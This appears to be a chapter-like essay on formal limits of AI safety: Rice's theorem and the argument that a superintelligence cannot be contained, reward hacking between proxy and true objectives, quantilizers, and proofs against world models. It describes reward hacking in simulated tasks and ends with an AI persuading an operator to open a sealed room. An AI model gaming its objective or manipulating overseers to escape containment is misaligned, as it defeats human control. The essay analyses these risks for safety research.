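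### Rice's theorem

Suppose the candidates are computer programs, and the designer wants to check each one for a certain property before running it. In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every possible program. A property of behaviour, such as never returning a negative number, depends on what a program does when it runs, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. A procedure decides the property if it always finishes and gives the right answer.

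The proof relies on Turing's earlier result that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a procedure could recognise every program that squares numbers. To find out whether a program *a* stops on an input *i*, we could write a new program that takes a number *n*, runs *a* on *i*, ignores the result and then returns *n*². The new program squares every number if *a* stops on *i*, and never returns anything if *a* runs for ever. The procedure would therefore reveal whether *a* stops, which contradicts Turing's result. A similar construction works for any other non-trivial property of behaviour.

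The theorem concerns a single procedure that must judge every program, so it does not rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that ignores its input and returns 7 never returns a negative number. A designer can also use a checker that accepts a program only if it comes with a valid proof that it has the property, much as a proof assistant accepts a theorem. Every program the checker accepts has the property, and the checker can reject the difficult cases without settling them.

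The checker also rejects some harmless programs. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could test these numbers in order and return −1 if it found an exception. If the conjecture is true, the program never returns a negative number, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so the checker must reject the program. Better mathematicians could not eliminate all such rejections. If every program could be proved either to have the property or to lack it, a procedure could decide the property for every program by going through all possible proofs in order of length. By Rice's theorem, no such procedure exists, so under any reliable set of rules for proofs, some programs have no proof either way.

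Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A program with 64 bits of memory, including the record of its place in the code, can be in only 2⁶⁴ different states. If it receives no further input and is still running after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. Running the program would therefore settle whether it stops, but this could take 585 years at a billion steps per second. A proof can be much quicker because it can cover all the states at once.

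### The claim that a superintelligence cannot be contained

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any person. They imagine a procedure that decides whether any given program, supplied with data about the world, would harm people. They describe a program that runs an arbitrary program *T* and harms people if *T* ever stops. To judge this program correctly, the procedure would have to determine whether *T* stops, so no such procedure can exist. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program, and conclude that containing it is an incomputable problem.

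The proof rules out a universal detector of harmful programs, but it doesn't show that a particular superintelligence couldn't be contained. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. By this definition, a strategy fails if it sometimes stops a harmless machine, though most people would regard that as caution. A checker that allows only actions proved harmless makes no other kind of mistake.

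A designer may still be able to prove some properties of a machine that can simulate any program. Suppose the designer encloses an arbitrary program *R* in a short program that gives *R* one minute to answer, passes the answer on if it is a whole number from 0 to 100, and otherwise returns 0. The combined program's output is always between 0 and 100, and the designer can prove this from the enclosing lines without analysing *R*. Alfonseca and colleagues use a similar idea in their proof when they treat running *T* as harmless because it is isolated from the outside world.

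Proving that a program will only output a number between 0 and 100 does not prove that the number's consequences will be safe, since a nurse could use it as the dose of a drug. Alfonseca and colleagues make a more persuasive practical argument. They argue that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but that a machine that helped with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need more freedom than these methods allow. This may be true, but it is a judgement about what would be useful, and the theorem does not support it. They also note that people run billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe, and accept that the theory of computation cannot settle whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

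People can prove a lot case by case, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' illustrations has since shown. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols among all the very simple programs of a given size that stop. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. At the time of their paper, the best program known of size five stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but there were about 40 possible rivals that nobody had managed to analyse. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge used a proof assistant to prove that no rival beats it.

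Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but argue that designers can construct provably aligned AIs from a finite set of provably aligned operations. They conclude that designers should build alignment into the architecture instead of imposing it on a finished model. They would also require every model to stop after a finite number of steps. This approach depends on properties that survive when the operations are combined. If no operation can make a non-negative number negative, for example, no sequence of them can either. A limit on the size of each change does not survive in the same way, because ten operations that each change a number by at most 1 can together change it by as much as 10.

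### Objectives that are safe to maximise

A designer could leave the search unrestricted and try to write an objective so good that raising it never makes things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that this is extremely demanding. They compare the true objective, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the objective the search actually receives. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and *J*(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. The two objectives form a hackable pair if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

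*J*proxy(π) > *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) < *J*true(π′)

If there are no such policies, a change that improves the proxy score can never lower the true score. The designer would know this in advance, whatever policies the search found.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, there are eight possible policies, and the true reward and the proxy form an unhackable pair. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy score means cleaning at least one more of the two rewarded rooms. The only other change can be leaving the kitchen dirty, so the total number of clean rooms cannot fall. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both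 the other rooms.

The same two objectives, which were unhackable for the eight fixed policies, become hackable once the robot can act at random. For example, one policy cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom gives them 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

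Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can choose their actions with any probabilities, a pair of objectives is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each objective rises steadily in one direction through the space of these frequencies. If the two directions differ even slightly, some small step raises one objective and lowers the other.

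For example, suppose the proxy values the kitchen at 0.99 instead of 1 and is otherwise correct. The robot becomes 10 percentage points more likely to clean the attic and 10.05 points less likely to clean the kitchen. Its proxy score rises by about 0.0005 and its true score falls by 0.0005. The designer cannot prevent this by restricting the search to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or to policies with almost no randomness, because both sets allow small changes in every direction.

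The result is different for a finite set of policies. As long as at least two of them behave differently, every true objective has a proxy that ranks the policies differently from it but never reverses one of its preferences. Such a proxy may, for instance, treat two policies as equal when one is really better. The set can be as large as the 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies available to a robot that faces 10 situations and always takes the same one of four actions in each. But the theorem only guarantees that a safe proxy exists. To confirm that a particular proxy is safe, the designer would have to write down the true objective and compare the two, and could then use the true objective instead.

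*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee for just two policies, a reference policy and the one that scores best on a repaired proxy. The repaired proxy and the true objective cannot rank these two in opposite orders. The guarantee helps a designer choose between them but does not cover any other policy the search might produce.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, since it treats a loss of 0.0005 the same as a disaster. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same criticism and proposes that a better definition would apply only to reasonable proxies and count an outcome as hacking only when the true reward falls below some threshold. Skalse and colleagues also note that a hackable pair does not guarantee hacking, because the search may never find the policies that make the pair hackable. They conclude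 that designers who optimise a proxy must limit either the set of policies or the strength of the optimisation.

### The effect of a stronger search

The simplest search draws *n* candidates at random and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the highest-scoring option in the whole search space exploits a mistake in the objective, and that a single random draw finds it with probability *p*. The search returns this option if it turns up at least once, which has probability

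1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a million, the results are as follows.

| Number of samples | Chance that the search returns the exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% |

Even if the objective and the options stay the same, a designer who tries 1,000 samples and finds no problem has learned little about what 1,000,000 will return. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the options to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly be safe, but a search may favour the rotten one. The paper also argues that a large, rich search space is bound to contain some options that work against the designer, and that only a sufficiently powerful search will find them.

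In this example, a designer could keep the risk below 1% by stopping at about 10,000 samples. But designers rarely know *p* for an exploit they have not imagined. They could estimate it by examining *N* random candidates. If none is an exploit, they can be 95% confident that *p* is less than about 3/*N*, and the search can then take about *N*/300 samples at a risk of 1%. They would have to examine 300 candidates for each one the search tries, so they would do better to return the best candidate they have already examined.

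The formula applies only to independent random draws. An evolutionary search such as Thompson's starts each generation from the best candidates so far, so it can reach a rare option in far fewer trials than random sampling would need. The number of trials therefore does not bound what it is likely to find.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit a search without knowing which options are dangerous. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced the idea, and Taylor presented it at a conference in 2016. The designer starts with a base distribution that gives the probability of each possible action, such as how likely a person is to take it. A *q*-quantilizer ranks the actions by the objective, keeps the best-scoring fraction *q* of the distribution, and chooses at random from that fraction. With *q* = 0.1, it chooses from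 the top tenth. With *q* = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero, it comes to choose the highest-scoring action that the base includes.

Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. When the quantilizer keeps a tenth of the distribution, the probabilities that remain have to add up to 1 again, so each of them becomes ten times larger. The rest become zero. An action on the boundary may be kept only in part, so for every action

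*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does and that the objective leaves out, with zero for a harmless action. The expected harm is then

Σ *Q*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) × *c*(*a*)

The quantilizer therefore does at most 1/*q* times as much harm, on average, as the base, even if the designer does not know which actions are harmful or why.

Suppose people who do a certain job cause $10,000 of damage one time in 100, an average of $100. A 0.1-quantilizer based on their behaviour would cause at most $1,000 of damage on average. It would reach that limit if all the harmful actions scored in the top tenth, because one in ten of its choices would then be harmful. A search that always took the highest-scoring action could cause $10,000 of damage every time.

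Returning the best of *n* random samples limits harm in a similar way. An action is at most *n* times as likely to appear among *n* draws as in a single draw, so the best of ten does at most ten times the harm of the base. Taylor proved that no method with the same limit on harm can do better on the objective than a quantilizer. If a method makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base does, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the limit would fail. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) also restates Taylor's result that no limit on harm holds for a method that may choose actions that never occur in the base.

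The inequality restricts good surprises as much as bad ones. If people would think of an excellent solution once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer will choose it at most once in 10,000. MONA misses good strategies that an overseer cannot recognise, and a quantilizer misses most of those that the base hardly ever produces. Reducing *q* makes such solutions more likely but raises the limit on harm by the same factor.

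The risk also builds up over many decisions. If the base has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each time, a 0.01-quantilizer could have a one-in-10,000 chance. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe could reach 63%. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and that the method depends strongly on the choice of base.

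Limiting harm to a multiple of the base's harm is reassuring only if the base does very little harm. Human behaviour is an obvious choice of base, but designers usually have only a sample of it and have to train a program to imitate it. Carey also shows that the guarantee can fail if unmeasured benefits offset unmeasured harms in the base. Suppose half the base's actions do $100 of good and half do $100 of harm, so that the average is zero. The guarantee would limit a 0.5-quantilizer's average loss to twice zero, which is zero, but the quantilizer might keep only the harmful half and lose $100 each time. The designer therefore has to average the harms without subtracting the benefits. That average is $50, and twice that is the $100 the quantilizer loses.

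Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing and objectives he had deliberately made imperfect. The objectives rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish, a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a pinball player for points it could earn by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Reinforcement learning exploited all three objectives, and the quantilizers did better than it by the true measure. But they clearly improved on plain imitation only with the hopping robot. They did slightly worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey points out that the quantilizers learned from limited recordings and only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

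### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving that an AI system is safe in its surroundings. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The system can come from any search and need not be interpretable. The paper compares this approach with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

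Such a proof applies to the real world only if the model is accurate. When Bird and Layzell simulated their evolved oscillators, the simulated circuits did not oscillate, so a proof about the simulation would not have applied to the real board. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but nobody can deliberately include an effect that nobody knows about. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a closely related objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough.

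They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. A system proved safe for *n* steps will then be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

Over 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if *ε* is one in a million but only 37% if it is one in a thousand. It is hard to find a trustworthy value of *ε*. Past errors are a guide, but they do not reveal an effect that no test has triggered. A search that uses the model to score its candidates makes this worse, because it favours candidates whose scores are inflated by the model's errors, as Sims's swimmers showed.

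The designer can also deliberately leave details out of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can allow a range of behaviour instead of predicting what a person will do. The verifier must show that the system is safe for everything in that range. For example, to prove that a fixed robot arm cannot hit anyone outside a fence, an engineer needs to know the arm's length and the fence's position, but not how visitors behave. This approach answers the objection better because the proof can cover behaviour nobody has thought of. However, widening the range makes the proof harder, and fewer useful systems will pass.

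Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only in a world predictable enough to model. This is plausible for an AI that plans, though its knowledge might be in a form that people could not read or check. The argument does not apply to a search by trial and error. Layzell's algorithm, for example, found a use for radio waves without a model of anything.

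Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Experts may notice that a written assumption is false, but they can more easily overlook one that is missing. The reply shows that other approaches have the same problem, but not that using a world model solves it.

The verifier has probably advanced most since 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped then that AI would make theorem proving much easier, and AlphaProof and the Lean proofs OpenAI published in October 2026 suggest that it has. But this work was in pure mathematics, which requires no model of the physical world.

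### Strategies that rest on unknown facts

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) extends the usual argument about Deep Blue from chess to every task, and concludes that nobody can predict all the actions of an AI more intelligent than any person. This means a designer cannot foresee every solution such an AI might find, though Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict some things about it. He still concludes that unpredictability makes a completely safe AI impossible. That does not follow, because a designer can sometimes prove that a system has a property without predicting what it will do.

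Such a proof may fail if the AI knows important facts that the designer does not. Writers on AI alignment call an AI strongly uncontainable if it can use such facts to form strategies that people would not recognise as successful even after seeing them. A tenth-century builder asked how to cool a house might have suggested a cooler site, or diverting a stream through the living room. The builder would not have recognised a complete blueprint of an air conditioner as a solution, because he did not know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature or that electricity can drive a motor. He might also have reasoned that a machine that gives off heat cannot cool a house. A proof based on that assumption could have been logically valid and still reached a false conclusion.

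People today know much more about which outcomes are impossible. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggests using the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities even in a world dominated by AI. For example, no AI, however intelligent, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Dalrymple and colleagues think there is good reason to believe that current physics is completely accurate in certain domains, and they would have the specification require the system to stay within them.

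Modern physics also sets a limit on air conditioners, including those that nobody has invented yet. If a machine moves heat from a house into warmer outside air, the power it needs is at least

heat removed per second × (*T*outside − *T*inside) / *T*inside

with both temperatures in kelvins. To keep a house at 22 °C (295 K) when it is 35 °C (308 K) outside, a machine that removes 1,000 watts of heat needs at least 1,000 × 13/295, or about 44 watts. A designer can be confident of this without knowing how the machine works.

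But the calculation assumes that the heat goes into the outside air. A suitable roof panel can cool the house without electricity by radiating heat to the sky, which is much colder. The panel obeys the laws of physics, but the limit doesn't apply to it because the designer wrongly assumed where the heat would go. The claim about lead and gold also depends on its exact wording, since nuclear reactions can turn one element into another.

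The comparison with the tenth century probably exaggerates how much undiscovered physics would matter to a designer. New theories have usually agreed with older ones over the range in which people had tested them well, which is why engineers can still use Newton's laws to build bridges. Known physics is most helpful for limiting a quantity such as energy or speed, and less helpful when the outcome depends on complicated facts about living things. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic without further information about human cells. Human psychology is harder still, because it has no comparably exact laws and people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. Even if an engineer can prove a limit on the power a computer in a sealed room will draw, they cannot prove that nothing on its screen will persuade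 an operator to open the door.
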